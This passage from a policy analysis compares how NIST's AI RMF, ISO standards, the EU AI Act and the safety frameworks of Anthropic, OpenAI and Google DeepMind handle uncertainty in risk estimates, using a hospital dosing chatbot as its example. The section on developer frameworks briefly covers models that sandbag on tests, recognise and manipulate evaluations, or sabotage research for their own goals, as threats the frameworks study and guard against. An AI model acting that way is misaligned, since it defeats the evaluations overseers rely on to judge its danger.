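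MEASURE 3.2 covers tracking risks that are difficult to assess with existing methods. The Playbook suggests sensible ways to reduce epistemic uncertainty about these risks, including ways for people to challenge faulty outputs, rewards for reporting faults, research with users, and consultation with people the system may affect. But it also advises organisations to determine "the rate of occurrence and severity level" of the same risks when they allocate resources or decide whether to go ahead. To follow this advice, the hospital has to produce the usual two numbers where the evidence is weakest, and the Playbook does not suggest that it give a range.

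### Ranking by impact and likelihood

Under MANAGE 1.2, the organisation decides which risks to treat first based on "impact, likelihood, and available resources or methods". NIST's *Manage* repeats the two-part definition of risk and recommends more oversight for systems where the organisation tolerates less risk. Neither includes how well the likelihood is known as a factor.

Suppose the hospital has two chatbots, one for adult wards and one for the children's ward, and a wrong dose from either could kill a patient.

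| | Adult chatbot | Children's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Doses checked | 10,000 | 50 |
| Wrong doses found | 200 | 1 |
| Measured error rate | 2% | 2% |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.7% to 2.3% | 0.05% to 10.6% |
| Likelihood under MAP 5.1 | 2% | 2% |
| Severity under MAP 5.1 | Possible death | Possible death |
| Priority under MANAGE 1.2 | Same | Same |

The hospital may well calculate both intervals during MEASURE. It can still enter the same likelihood for both chatbots and give them the same priority, even though the children's chatbot could be wrong five times as often as its test suggests. Another thousand checks would be worth much more on the children's ward than on the adult wards, but nothing in MANAGE 1.2 would lead the hospital to start there.

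A Playbook suggestion under MANAGE 2.1 partly fills the gap. NIST advises organisations to identify ways of allocating resources to systems "with high uncertainty or where risk management is insufficient", and lists these alongside high-risk systems and systems that update themselves. This would give an organisation a reason to pay extra attention to the children's chatbot, because the evidence about it is thin. However, NIST does not explain what counts as high uncertainty or how to weigh it against a high likelihood, and organisations are free to skip the suggestion.

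Other parts of MANAGE deal with unexpected problems. The organisation has procedures to follow when it identifies a previously unknown risk (MANAGE 2.3) and the means to switch off a system that does not work as intended (MANAGE 2.4). Both can limit the damage from risks it did not foresee, but they take effect only after it has noticed a problem, so they are little help in choosing which unknowns to investigate beforehand.

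In NIST's defence, the framework describes outcomes and leaves the methods open. MANAGE begins from the results of MAP and MEASURE, which can include confidence intervals and lists of unmeasured risks. A hospital could record the strength of the evidence for each rating, or raise a rating when the evidence is thin, and still follow the framework. NIST has also issued separate guidance on the statistics of AI evaluations. NIST therefore leaves organisations to notice the gap themselves, but this does not show that the gap leads to worse decisions.

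A hospital using the NIST framework could compile a long and careful file on a chatbot, covering its excluded uses, its measured error rate, the limits of the tests, the risks that nobody could measure, and evidence that it declines questions outside its scope. The file could still omit the evidence behind each likelihood rating, any sign that this evidence affected the order of priorities, and any test of whether the chatbot's confidence helps a nurse tell right doses from wrong ones.

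### What the Generative AI Profile adds

The original framework predates most organisations' use of chatbots. In July 2024 NIST published the *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (NIST AI 600-1), a supplement for systems that produce text, images and other content. It covers twelve areas of risk and, by Dhiman's count, proposes more than 200 actions, arranged under the framework's subcategories.

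One of the twelve areas is confabulation, NIST's term for hallucination. NIST defines it as the confident presentation of false content, including output that departs from the user's prompt or contradicts the system's earlier statements. It describes confabulation as a natural result of how these models work. According to NIST, part of the danger is that users may believe a false answer because the system states it confidently. NIST gives the example of a false summary of a patient's records that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis or treatment. It adds that a model may also invent reasoning or citations to support a wrong answer, making it more persuasive.

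This comes close to describing uncertainty about an answer, since it concerns the gap between how sure a system sounds and how likely it is to be right. The actions that follow mostly check the system's outputs against external information. They include comparing outputs with known correct answers, checking facts, and verifying the sources and citations the system gives. For the hospital, that would mean comparing the chatbot's doses with a drug reference and confirming that any guideline it cites exists. These checks can find errors and establish how common they are. None of them requires a confidence score, a calibration test or a rule for when the chatbot should decline to answer.

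The supplement gives even less guidance on knowledge limits. Its actions under MAP 2.2 concern the system's dependence on outside data and its interaction with external networks. They would not help a hospital identify the drugs on which its chatbot's knowledge is weakest.

The supplement is more useful on uncertainty about the system. It warns organisations against judging a system's abilities from narrow or anecdotal tests. It also suggests modelling the measurement error of each metric used before deployment, including the metric's bias and variance. Suppose two pharmacists judge whether each dose is acceptable and disagree on 5% of them. Their disagreement is larger than the 2% error rate the hospital is trying to measure, so the reported figure depends heavily on who did the marking. A model of measurement error could reveal this problem, which an ordinary confidence interval would miss.

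NIST asks organisations to explain why they cannot quantify certain risks, for example because of technical limits or a lack of resources. It also asks them to include these risks when they consider how much risk the system adds, which goes further than the documentation in MEASURE 1.1. NIST does not explain how to combine unquantified risks with quantified ones.

In its supplement on generative AI, NIST acknowledges that some risks are hard to estimate because the technology has such a wide range of uses, developers reveal little about their training data, and the science of measuring AI is immature. It therefore concentrates on risks with existing evidence and sets aside more speculative ones from future systems. This is a reasonable way to keep a guidance document practical, but it means that a risk can be left out entirely because evidence is missing.

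The supplement also keeps the original definition of risk. It recommends ranking harms from content of uncertain origin, such as deepfakes, by likelihood and potential impact. It adds no actions under MANAGE 1.2, so the children's chatbot and the adult one would still have the same priority.

### The revision under way

NIST is revising AI RMF 1.0. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed it to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Those changes do not affect the definition of risk or how organisations rank risks. NIST had already planned a formal review of the framework by 2028. It intends to update the Playbook after the revision, so the Playbook's advice still follows the 2023 text.

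NIST is also preparing guidance for particular industries. According to its *AI Risk Management Framework* web page, NIST released a concept note on April 7, 2026 for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, which will point operators towards specific risk management practices. The US government counts health care among its critical infrastructure sectors, so the finished profile could apply to the hospital. The profile would be a good place to require a statement of how strong the evidence is for each likelihood, because operators often have to plan for failures too rare to have produced much data.

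## How ISO standards and the EU AI Act treat uncertainty

The European Union's AI Act, like NIST's framework, defines risk by likelihood and severity. ISO, the international standards body, defines risk in terms of uncertainty, and in its general guidance it asks organisations to report how good their evidence is. ISO's standards for AI add little about how to measure uncertainty, and a specification intended to fill this gap is at an early stage. The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to declare accuracy figures, but not uncertainty intervals for those figures or confidence scores for individual answers.

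### Two definitions of risk

ISO's *Risk management* (2018), better known as ISO 31000, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". An effect is any departure from what the organisation expected, good or bad. The hospital may want its chatbot to give correct doses and to save nurses time. It cannot be sure how the chatbot will affect either aim, so there is risk to both, even if one of the results turns out better than expected.

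Article 3(2) of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) defines risk in almost the same words as ISO/IEC Guide 51, a product safety guide that ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish for people who write safety standards. Both define risk as the combination of how probable harm is and how severe it would be. Researchers often use the same two factors. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) describes risk analysis as the step that evaluates the likelihood and severity of hazards.

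Like NIST's definition, the product-safety definition lets an assessor leave out how well the probability and severity of harm are known, so the hospital's adult and children's chatbots would again count as equal risks. When nobody can estimate a harm's probability, the assessor also has to invent a number or drop the harm. ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, uses the same definition, but it sensibly requires manufacturers to list the possible consequences in such cases and take them into account without a probability.

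ISO 31000 defines risk in terms of the organisation's own objectives, so a hospital that cared only about nurses' time and its legal costs could give patients little weight. Article 9 of the AI Act requires the assessment to cover risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, whatever the company's aims.

The 2009 edition of ISO 31000 was clearer about ignorance than the current one. It described uncertainty as a lack of information about an event, its consequences or its likelihood. This includes ordinary chance, since nobody has full information about the next coin toss, as well as doubt about the likelihood itself. The risk therefore explicitly included not knowing whether the children's chatbot is wrong 2% or 10% of the time.

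ISO removed that explanation in 2018. According to a remaining note, people usually express risk in terms of its sources, possible events, their consequences and their likelihood. The likelihood may be "determined objectively or subjectively", so the hospital could enter a count of wrong doses for one chatbot and a manager's hunch for the other. ISO now lists the standard as due for revision and could restore the explanation then.

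### What ISO asks about the evidence

ISO 31000 partly makes up for this in its advice on how to carry out an assessment. One of its eight principles is to use the best available information and to allow explicitly for "any limitations and uncertainties" in it. The clause on risk analysis says more specifically that analysts should consider sensitivity and confidence levels as well as likelihood and consequences. They should also record the quality of their information, their assumptions and the limits of their methods, and pass all this on to decision-makers. When evaluating the risk, decision-makers can ask for further analysis.

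A hospital analyst who followed this advice would tell the managers that the children's figure comes from only 50 doses and that the true error rate could be as high as 10.6%. The managers could then order more checks before deciding anything else. NIST's step for ranking risks, MANAGE 1.2, does not include this advice.

IEC 31010, a companion standard on assessment techniques listed in the bibliography of ISO 31000, distinguishes aleatory from epistemic uncertainty, which NIST's framework does not. It also advises analysts to tell decision makers about the uncertainties in an analysis and what they imply. Analysts can work out the implications through sensitivity analysis, in which they change an input and see how far the result moves. The wide interval hardly matters if the hospital would keep the children's chatbot at any error rate up to 15%, but the hospital needs more data if it would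 withdraw the chatbot at 5%.

Both standards make recommendations but leave open how to follow them, so the hospital could put one sentence about the 50 doses in an appendix that nobody reads when setting priorities. Still, an organisation that took the advice seriously would tell its managers most of what they need to know about uncertainty in what is known about the system. Neither standard covers uncertainty about a single answer from a chatbot, which is unsurprising in guidance meant for every kind of risk.

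### What the AI standards add

Dhiman explains that ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, adapts ISO 31000 to AI. It follows the older standard clause by clause, so the advice on confidence levels and quality of information carries over. It mainly adds a list of objectives for AI, such as fairness and robustness, and a list of sources of risk, such as complex environments, opaque models and immature technology. These lists can help the hospital find gaps in its knowledge. For example, it might realise that nobody has tested the chatbot on patients who take five drugs at once. But they do not provide a way to estimate how often the chatbot fails on such patients, or to check whether its confidence matches its accuracy.

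ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, covers the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI. Unlike 23894, which is guidance, it sets requirements against which an outside auditor can certify an organisation. According to Dhiman, a certificate typically lasts three years, with an audit every year. The standard has 38 controls under nine objectives, and a list of risk sources that includes model drift, a change in a model's performance over time. The organisation must assess its AI risks, and must separately assess a system's effect on people or society where that effect could be large.

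ISO/IEC 42001 also keeps the explanation of uncertainty that ISO removed from ISO 31000, because that explanation is part of the template for ISO's management system standards. The explanation, quoted in *Risk*, a glossary entry from the EU Agency for Railways (ERA), counts a lack of knowledge about likelihood as uncertainty. However, this wording has little effect on what an organisation must do. The standard requires a realistic estimate of likelihood where applicable, but does not specify how much evidence the estimate needs.

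Dhiman stresses that ISO/IEC 42001 governs an organisation's processes, not individual systems. The hospital could earn a certificate by rating both chatbots with a consistent, documented method and reviewing the ratings on schedule, even if both chatbots received the same rating. The certificate would be good evidence that the hospital is well organised, but would only weakly support the claim that it knows how often its chatbots are wrong.

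### A specification for measuring uncertainty

ISO and IEC are working on a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 25223, about uncertainty quantification, which means estimating how uncertain a model, an algorithm or a particular result is. BSI, the UK's standards body, posted the proposal for comment as *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems*. The proposal lists nine related documents, including ISO/IEC 23894 and standards on terminology, transparency and the robustness of neural networks, and concludes that they do not consider the subject in detail. ISO/IEC 42001 is not on the list, but much the same could be said of it.

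According to the proposal, training data often cannot represent everything a system will encounter in use, so some situations will arise that its developers did not cover well. Good uncertainty estimates would help to detect those situations when they occur. The specification will apply to every stage of a system's life. It will cover terminology (clause 3), the main aspects of the subject (clause 4), some applications (clause 5), the available methods (clause 6), and guidance and requirements (clause 7), with further explanations and examples in annexes. Clause 7 is likely to matter most to organisations, because the proposal calls for objectively verifiable criteria.

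Germany's standards body, DIN, has already published *Uncertainty quantification in machine learning* (2024), or DIN SPEC 92005. It covers the same subjects in the same clauses as the international project, which suggests that the project builds on it. Fraunhofer IESE, a research institute that helped to write the document, notes on its page *DIN SPEC 92005* that anyone can obtain the document free of charge. Michael Kläs, deputy chairman for the document, calls it a major step but admits to being "somewhat biased".

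The German requirements fall under twelve headings, including statistical confidence, calibration and overconfidence. NIST's framework has no separate outcome for any of these. One annex of the German document explains the difference between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and another lists common ways to measure calibration and to correct a model whose confidence is wrong.

The worked examples are a drone that looks for its landing pad and a system that recognises traffic signs. A sign recogniser chooses from a fixed set of signs, so its developers can easily compare its predicted probabilities with how often it is right. For a chatbot that writes free text, someone first has to decide which answers are correct and which differently worded answers mean the same thing.

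Even so, the "uncertainty wrapper" described in the German document might suit the hospital. This is a separate program that uses the circumstances in which a model produced an output to estimate how reliable that output is. For the dosing chatbot, these might include the ward, the type of drug and whether the nurse had entered the patient's weight. The hospital would not have to rely on the chatbot's own confidence, which post-training can distort, but it would need enough checked doses from each kind of circumstance to build the wrapper.

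The international version has progressed slowly. ISO/IEC registered the project on August 6, 2024 at stage 20.00, the start of drafting. The ISO catalogue lists no later stage, although it records that a working group has prepared a draft. By comparison, ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), one of the nine related documents, became a draft international standard in December 2025. According to DIN, a joint group on functional safety is responsible for TS 25223. Functional safety concerns whether control systems, such as those in industrial machinery, work correctly or fail safely, so the specification may well be more useful to makers of drones than to users of chatbots.

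### Which systems the AI Act covers

The AI Act is binding law, but its strictest rules apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Most of these rules apply to the provider, the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. The Act deals separately with general-purpose models, such as the one inside the hospital's chatbot, partly through a code of practice.

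Dhiman reports that legal scholars commonly observe that a system's class depends mainly on whether its intended purpose is on a list, not on a measured probability and severity of harm. The definition of risk in Article 3(2) therefore does little to determine which systems the strict rules cover. When evidence is thin, this has the advantage that the provider of a listed system cannot avoid the rules by pointing out that nobody has measured its risk. But a new use that is not on the lists gets no extra scrutiny, even if nobody knows how dangerous it is.

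A chatbot sold for calculating doses would probably be high-risk, because the EU generally treats software that informs treatment decisions as a medical device that an outside body must assess, and such devices are on one of the lists. A general chatbot that nurses ask about doses would probably not be high-risk, since its provider did not intend it for that purpose.

If the hospital itself turned a general chatbot into a dosing tool, it could become the provider and take on the provider's duties. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, the original provider would then have to tell the hospital about the system's known limitations and the ways it fails, and give the hospital technical access for testing. However, an original provider that has clearly ruled out high-risk uses is exempt, so the hospital would know least about the systems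 whose makers had advised against such use.

### Accuracy figures without error bars

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage the system's risks throughout its life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, estimate those that could arise in normal use or foreseeable misuse, and evaluate any others found by monitoring the system after it goes on sale. It must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18, which would matter for a children's chatbot. Monitoring should reduce uncertainty over time, provided someone checks enough of the system's outputs.

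Article 9 also requires testing against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has set in advance, but it does not require any particular level of confidence that the system meets them. Suppose the threshold is an error rate of 5%. The adult chatbot passes, and even the top of its 95% confidence interval is only 2.3%. The children's chatbot also passes, with 1 wrong dose in 50, although its interval extends to 10.6%.

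A bad system can pass a test this small. A chatbot that gave wrong doses 10% of the time, twice the permitted rate, would have about an 11% chance of passing by making no more than 2 errors in 50. A provider that found 1 error would need to have checked at least 93 doses to show with 95% confidence that the true rate was below 5%.

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions for use, along with the metrics behind it. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, which shows the Act as amended, the instructions must also state the accuracy that users can expect and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. When appropriate, they must also describe how the system performs for particular groups of people and give relevant information about the test data.

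| Article | What the provider must do about accuracy | Interval around the figure | Confidence score for each output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Test against metrics and thresholds set in advance | Not required | Not required |
| 13 | Include the expected accuracy and its metrics in the instructions | Not required | Not required |
| 15 | Reach an appropriate level of accuracy and declare it | Not required | Not required |

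These rules would still give the hospital more information than many developers now publish. It would learn the expected error rate, perhaps separately for children, and the known conditions that make errors more likely. But if the provider declared an error rate of 2% for children, the hospital might not learn that the figure came from 50 doses. The information on test data could include the number of test cases, but only if the provider considered it relevant and appropriate.

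*Recital 74*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, is a reasonable basis for expecting more from a provider. It urges providers to describe performance clearly, without misunderstandings or misleading statements, and a figure of 2% based on 50 doses is arguably misleading without error bars. The recital also refers to EU law on measuring instruments such as weighing machines. Metrology, the science of measurement, has long-established rules for stating how uncertain a measured value is, which the Act's drafters could have used as a model for error bars. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties.

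Article 15 also requires robustness. In a legal analysis, Finck and co-authors (2025) interpret robustness and cybersecurity as requiring resilience against disruptions to a system's performance. The chatbot would be robust in this sense if misspelt drug names did not affect the doses it gave, but it could still be wrong at a rate that nobody had measured well.

Confidence scores for individual answers have a weaker basis in the Act. Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and its instructions must, "where applicable", include information that helps them do so. A provider could meet this requirement by attaching a score to each dose, or by explaining in writing what the chatbot is for and when to consult a pharmacist. Article 14, on human oversight, deals with the tendency to rely too much on a system's output but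 does not require a score either.

It is reasonable to leave scores out. Chatbots' high-confidence answers are often wrong, so a rule that only required a score could lead nurses to trust bad doses more. A useful rule would also have to require a calibration test on the kind of question the system will face. This argument does not justify leaving out intervals on accuracy figures. Statisticians have standard ways to calculate them, a provider that has tested its system already has the data, and an interval would have shown immediately that the two chatbots' figures differ in quality.

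### What European standards could add

The Act leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Once the EU has published a reference to such a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The bodies' programme includes standards on risk management and on accuracy and robustness. Either could add requirements that Articles 9, 13 and 15 omit, such as a minimum number of test cases or an uncertainty interval for each declared figure. Draft standards do not create this presumption, so for now a provider can satisfy the wording of Article 15 with a single number.

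These standards are late. The European Union gave the delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules in the Digital Omnibus, along with delays in setting up national authorities. The Omnibus did not reword Articles 9, 13 or 15, but it changed when they apply:

| High-risk systems | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency | December 2, 2027 |
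| Products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices, and their safety components | August 2, 2028 |

The rules for the Annex III systems were previously due to start applying on August 2, 2026. The 2028 date would apply to a dosing chatbot that counts as a medical device.

The rules for such products may also change before then. By August 2, 2027, the Commission must specify which requirements in Articles 9 to 15 providers can replace with existing product law that protects people at least as well. It must also request standards that cover both the AI Act and product law. How the maker of a dosing chatbot has to report accuracy may therefore depend as much on medical device rules as on Article 15.

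Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. If the hospital bought its dosing chatbot in 2027 and the design stayed the same, the provider might never have to declare the chatbot's accuracy under the Act. Replacing the underlying language model, which developers do often, would probably count as a significant change. For systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, the exemption ends no later than August 2, 2030.

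## How developers' safety frameworks decide under uncertainty

The largest AI developers use frameworks they wrote themselves to decide whether a model is safe to release. These frameworks deal with rare but extreme harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Developers cannot measure these risks by counting incidents, so they test for the capabilities that would make such harms possible. The results are often inconclusive. Anthropic in 2025 and OpenAI in 2026 both strengthened their safeguards because they could not rule out a dangerous capability, though their frameworks only partly require them to do so.

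### From a threshold to a warning

A safety framework starts with a capability threshold, which describes an ability that would call for stronger protection if a model had it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons, which a model meets if it gives people with only basic relevant training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing such a model. A model with "Critical" capability needs safeguards during development too, because it could do serious harm before anyone outside the company uses it.

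OpenAI runs automated tests of related skills, such as troubleshooting laboratory procedures, because a direct test would mean letting novices try to build a weapon. It decides in advance what score would suggest that the model may have crossed the threshold, and checks the results with slower "deep dives", which can include laboratory studies and questioning by experts.

The score also depends on how hard the testers try. Users may later find better prompts or connect the model to better tools, so OpenAI treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. To get closer to the model's full ability, the company tests a version that rarely refuses dangerous requests, using the highest settings and the best supporting software available.

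Models also improve between tests, so a test has to give a warning while a model is still some way below the threshold. Anthropic's first framework, from 2023, aimed for a sixfold buffer in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the algorithms. For example, three times the computing power at three times the efficiency is a ninefold increase. Anthropic tested its models at least every time effective compute had grown fourfold, so a sixfold buffer would have left a factor of 1.5 to spare.

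In October 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying a numerical size for the buffer meant to protect against uncertainty. It explains in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the science of testing was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) also admits that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the buffer, because no available technique could predict it with confidence. The company had relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

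### When the tests are inconclusive

The three best-known frameworks differ most in what happens after an unclear result. Google DeepMind's wording below comes from the February 2025 version of its framework, which *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (Collman, Rogero and Brewer) quotes at length. The company has since revised it.

| Framework | If the evidence is unclear | Commitment to stop or delay |
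|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Keep existing safeguards and argue the case in a published risk report | Only in certain situations that depend on competitors |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | An internal advisory group can order deeper tests; work on safeguards starts early if the model seems likely to cross a threshold | Halt development at Critical until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
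| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | A test score above an "alert threshold" leads to a response plan | The plan "may" put release or development on hold |

Anthropic's rule used to be stricter. From October 2024, it required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold, and stronger safeguards if there was no such case. Uncertainty about whether a model was far enough from a threshold was therefore a reason to strengthen safeguards, whereas NIST's ranking step lets an organisation disregard its uncertainty.

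OpenAI leaves more to judgement. If the automated scores are below the warning level, its advisory group may conclude that the model lacks the capability. If the scores are high, the group can ask for a deep dive, but OpenAI does not specify what happens if the deep dive is inconclusive too. OpenAI does have a plan for "sandbagging", in which a model does worse on a test than it would in real use. It plans to find a way of testing that overcomes the problem, or else to assume a conservative upper bound on the model's ability.

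Newer models more often show signs of recognising when they are being tested, which weakens the evidence from tests. Anthropic warns that AI may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate testing.

### Two models that developers could not clear

In May 2025, as Anthropic prepared to release Claude Opus 4, it could not rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. It had ruled this out for earlier models. Although it had not established that Opus 4 had this ability, it activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. These include programs that screen prompts and replies for dangerous content, payments to outsiders who find ways around the safeguards, and tighter security against theft of the model's weights.

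When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it described a "zone of ambiguity" around biological risk (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could not make a strong argument that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not prove that the risk was high, because knowing biology is different from making a weapon. Anthropic also supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results remained ambiguous. This uncertainty is epistemic, so a good enough trial could remove it. However, more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish, so the trial may answer the question only for a model that the developer has already replaced.

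In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling out a crossing was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Rather than depend on these assessments, Anthropic published the kind of report that crossing the threshold would have required, on the risk that the model might sabotage work while pursuing goals of its own. This precaution was easy to take because the company could write the report whether or not its judgement was right.

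On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

OpenAI's framework calls for extra safeguards on any model that the company forecasts will reach Critical, and a halt once a model reaches that level, but Astra's status was still uncertain. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company required its strictest security for all work involving Astra. Some training and testing continued under those conditions, while a significant number of other jobs stayed paused until they could meet them. The company also stopped reinforcement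 learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It attributed the wider slowdown partly to a separate security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that further tests confirmed on September 1 that Astra met the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. If OpenAI had waited for confirmation before acting, work on Astra would have continued for another 25 days under weaker security.

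Precaution therefore gave OpenAI time to find out whether its safeguards were needed, which Anthropic never quite did, probably because the risks differ in how they can be tested. A developer can let a model attack a copy of a real computer system and see whether it gets in, but it cannot safely let a novice finish a biological weapon with a model's help. When the decisive test is impossible, a company may have to keep a safeguard indefinitely even if it adopted it as a temporary measure.

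### Why Anthropic changed its rule

Indefinite precaution is easier to accept when it costs little. Anthropic found that it could apply the ASL-3 protections on its own and at reasonable cost, but expected that it might not be able to do so at higher levels. It cites RAND, a US research organisation, which judged in a report that the security needed to stop the most capable states from stealing a model is "currently not possible".

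According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The February 2026 rewrite replaced that unconditional promise. Anthropic now argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe.

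Uncertainty also contributed to the change because Anthropic found that its own doubts weakened its case to outsiders. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. A company can take precautions against a danger it cannot confirm, but persuading competitors to do the same on the same evidence is much harder.

Anthropic's current policy commits it to delaying a highly capable model in two cases. If it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can make such an argument and it has not yet matched their safeguards. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions apply. It can therefore be free to continue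 because it is unsure about its competitors, whereas it previously had to act when it was unsure about a model. It keeps the right to pause in other circumstances and says it would strongly consider doing so, but does not commit to it.

The new policy does help outsiders judge the risk. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months covering its evidence, its safeguards and the remaining risk, and it must acknowledge when it considers that risk significant. Outside reviewers must examine the report if it covers a model past the threshold for automated research and leaves out important information. This requirement applies only after Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the threshold, though a trust that helps oversee the company can also request a review.

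Even the meaning of that threshold has been uncertain. The policy defines it partly as a doubling in the rate of AI progress, and Anthropic clarified the definition in April 2026 and again in July. Anthropic decided that a model would not count if it greatly sped up research while other factors slowed progress by as much. Testing could not have settled this question, because the uncertainty was about what the company wanted to detect.

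OpenAI is moving towards a heavier burden of proof. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this would be a "safety case", a comprehensive argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration and was still working on a framework to put it into practice.

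### What the EU Code of Practice requires

European rules set some limits on this freedom. Developers can choose to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, and follow its commitments to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's chapter on safety and security applies to the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk". Anthropic says that frameworks like its own helped inform early AI policies, including this code.

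A developer that signs has to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk. It also defines risk tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, and uses them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. That decision must include a "safety margin" in case the model becomes more capable after the assessment, the tests did not bring out its full ability, or people get around the safeguards.

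The Code thus makes uncertainty part of the decision, which Article 9 of the Act does not do for the provider of a dosing chatbot. But it does not set the size of the margin, and a developer may express its risk estimate as a number, a range or a word such as "moderate". Two developers with the same evidence could therefore adopt very different margins and both follow the Code. Anthropic's experience with the sixfold buffer suggests why the drafters might have avoided setting a figure.

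### Whether the frameworks imply too much confidence

Collman and colleagues published their critique in April 2025 through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for warning that superintelligent AI would probably be disastrous. They examined five frameworks, including Anthropic's from March 2025 and OpenAI's from December 2023. They argue that developers guard against the dangers they have thought of and the capabilities their tests detect, but make no allowance for those they miss. They compare this to crossing a minefield, where it makes sense to avoid the mines you can detect and build a better detector, but you also need a plan for the mines the detector misses.

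Collman and colleagues illustrate the problem by adding words that the companies left out. Google DeepMind, for example, described its protections for models that "pose risks of severe harm". They change this to models that "we assess to" pose such risks, because a dangerous model that passed the tests would not get those protections.

The charge of overconfidence is too strong for capabilities that a developer already suspects. A developer that adds safeguards whenever it cannot rule a capability out does not need to know whether the model has it. Anthropic applied such a precautionary rule to Claude Opus 4 a month after the critique appeared. OpenAI's revised framework, published the same month as the critique, treats test results as a lower bound, as Collman and colleagues argue every developer should.

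It is more convincing when a test raises no suspicion. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous capability. Its test misses the capability 30% of the time and gives a false alarm 10% of the time. If the test finds nothing, the chance that the model is dangerous after all is

$$\frac{0.2\times0.3}{0.2\times0.3+0.8\times0.9}\approx 7.7\%.$$

If the model recognises the test and hides its ability often enough to raise the miss rate to 60%, the figure is about 14%. An affirmative case for safety that rests on the same test has the same weakness. OpenAI wants its tests to have "high recall", meaning a low miss rate, but its framework does not give a maximum.

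Precaution also does little about dangers that nobody has listed. In the version of its framework that Collman and colleagues examined, Anthropic committed to showing that it had not overlooked any single threat that carried substantial risk. They point out that many small risks can add up. If a developer had left out 50 independent threats, each with a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 4.9%. The same version left out extreme persuasive ability because Anthropic did not yet understand it well enough, but poor understanding is little evidence that the risk is small.

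OpenAI's current framework has a similar gap. A capability goes on its main list only if the company can identify a plausible route to severe harm and measure the capability. Capabilities that fail either test can go on a second list for further research, with looser commitments. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the second list in 2025, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside classified settings. It also cited physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material, which are a better reason for the move.

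Collman and colleagues want developers to publish numbers for the total risk they expect to cause, the chance that their tests miss something, and the most risk they would accept. They acknowledge that some of these numbers would be guesses, but argue that the public would learn more from a rough estimate, such as a 5% chance of catastrophe by some unforeseen route, than from no estimate, because a 20% risk and a 0.2% risk call for different decisions.

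Developers have reason to doubt that they could produce good numerical estimates, as the abandoned buffer shows, and a poor one might give false reassurance. But a developer that proceeds has judged the risk acceptable, whether or not it states a figure. Anthropic says its new reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models". Its policy requires an overall assessment and an explanation of why the benefits justify the risk, but it sets no probability of catastrophe above which the company would have to stop.

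## Whether a risk score hides what is not known

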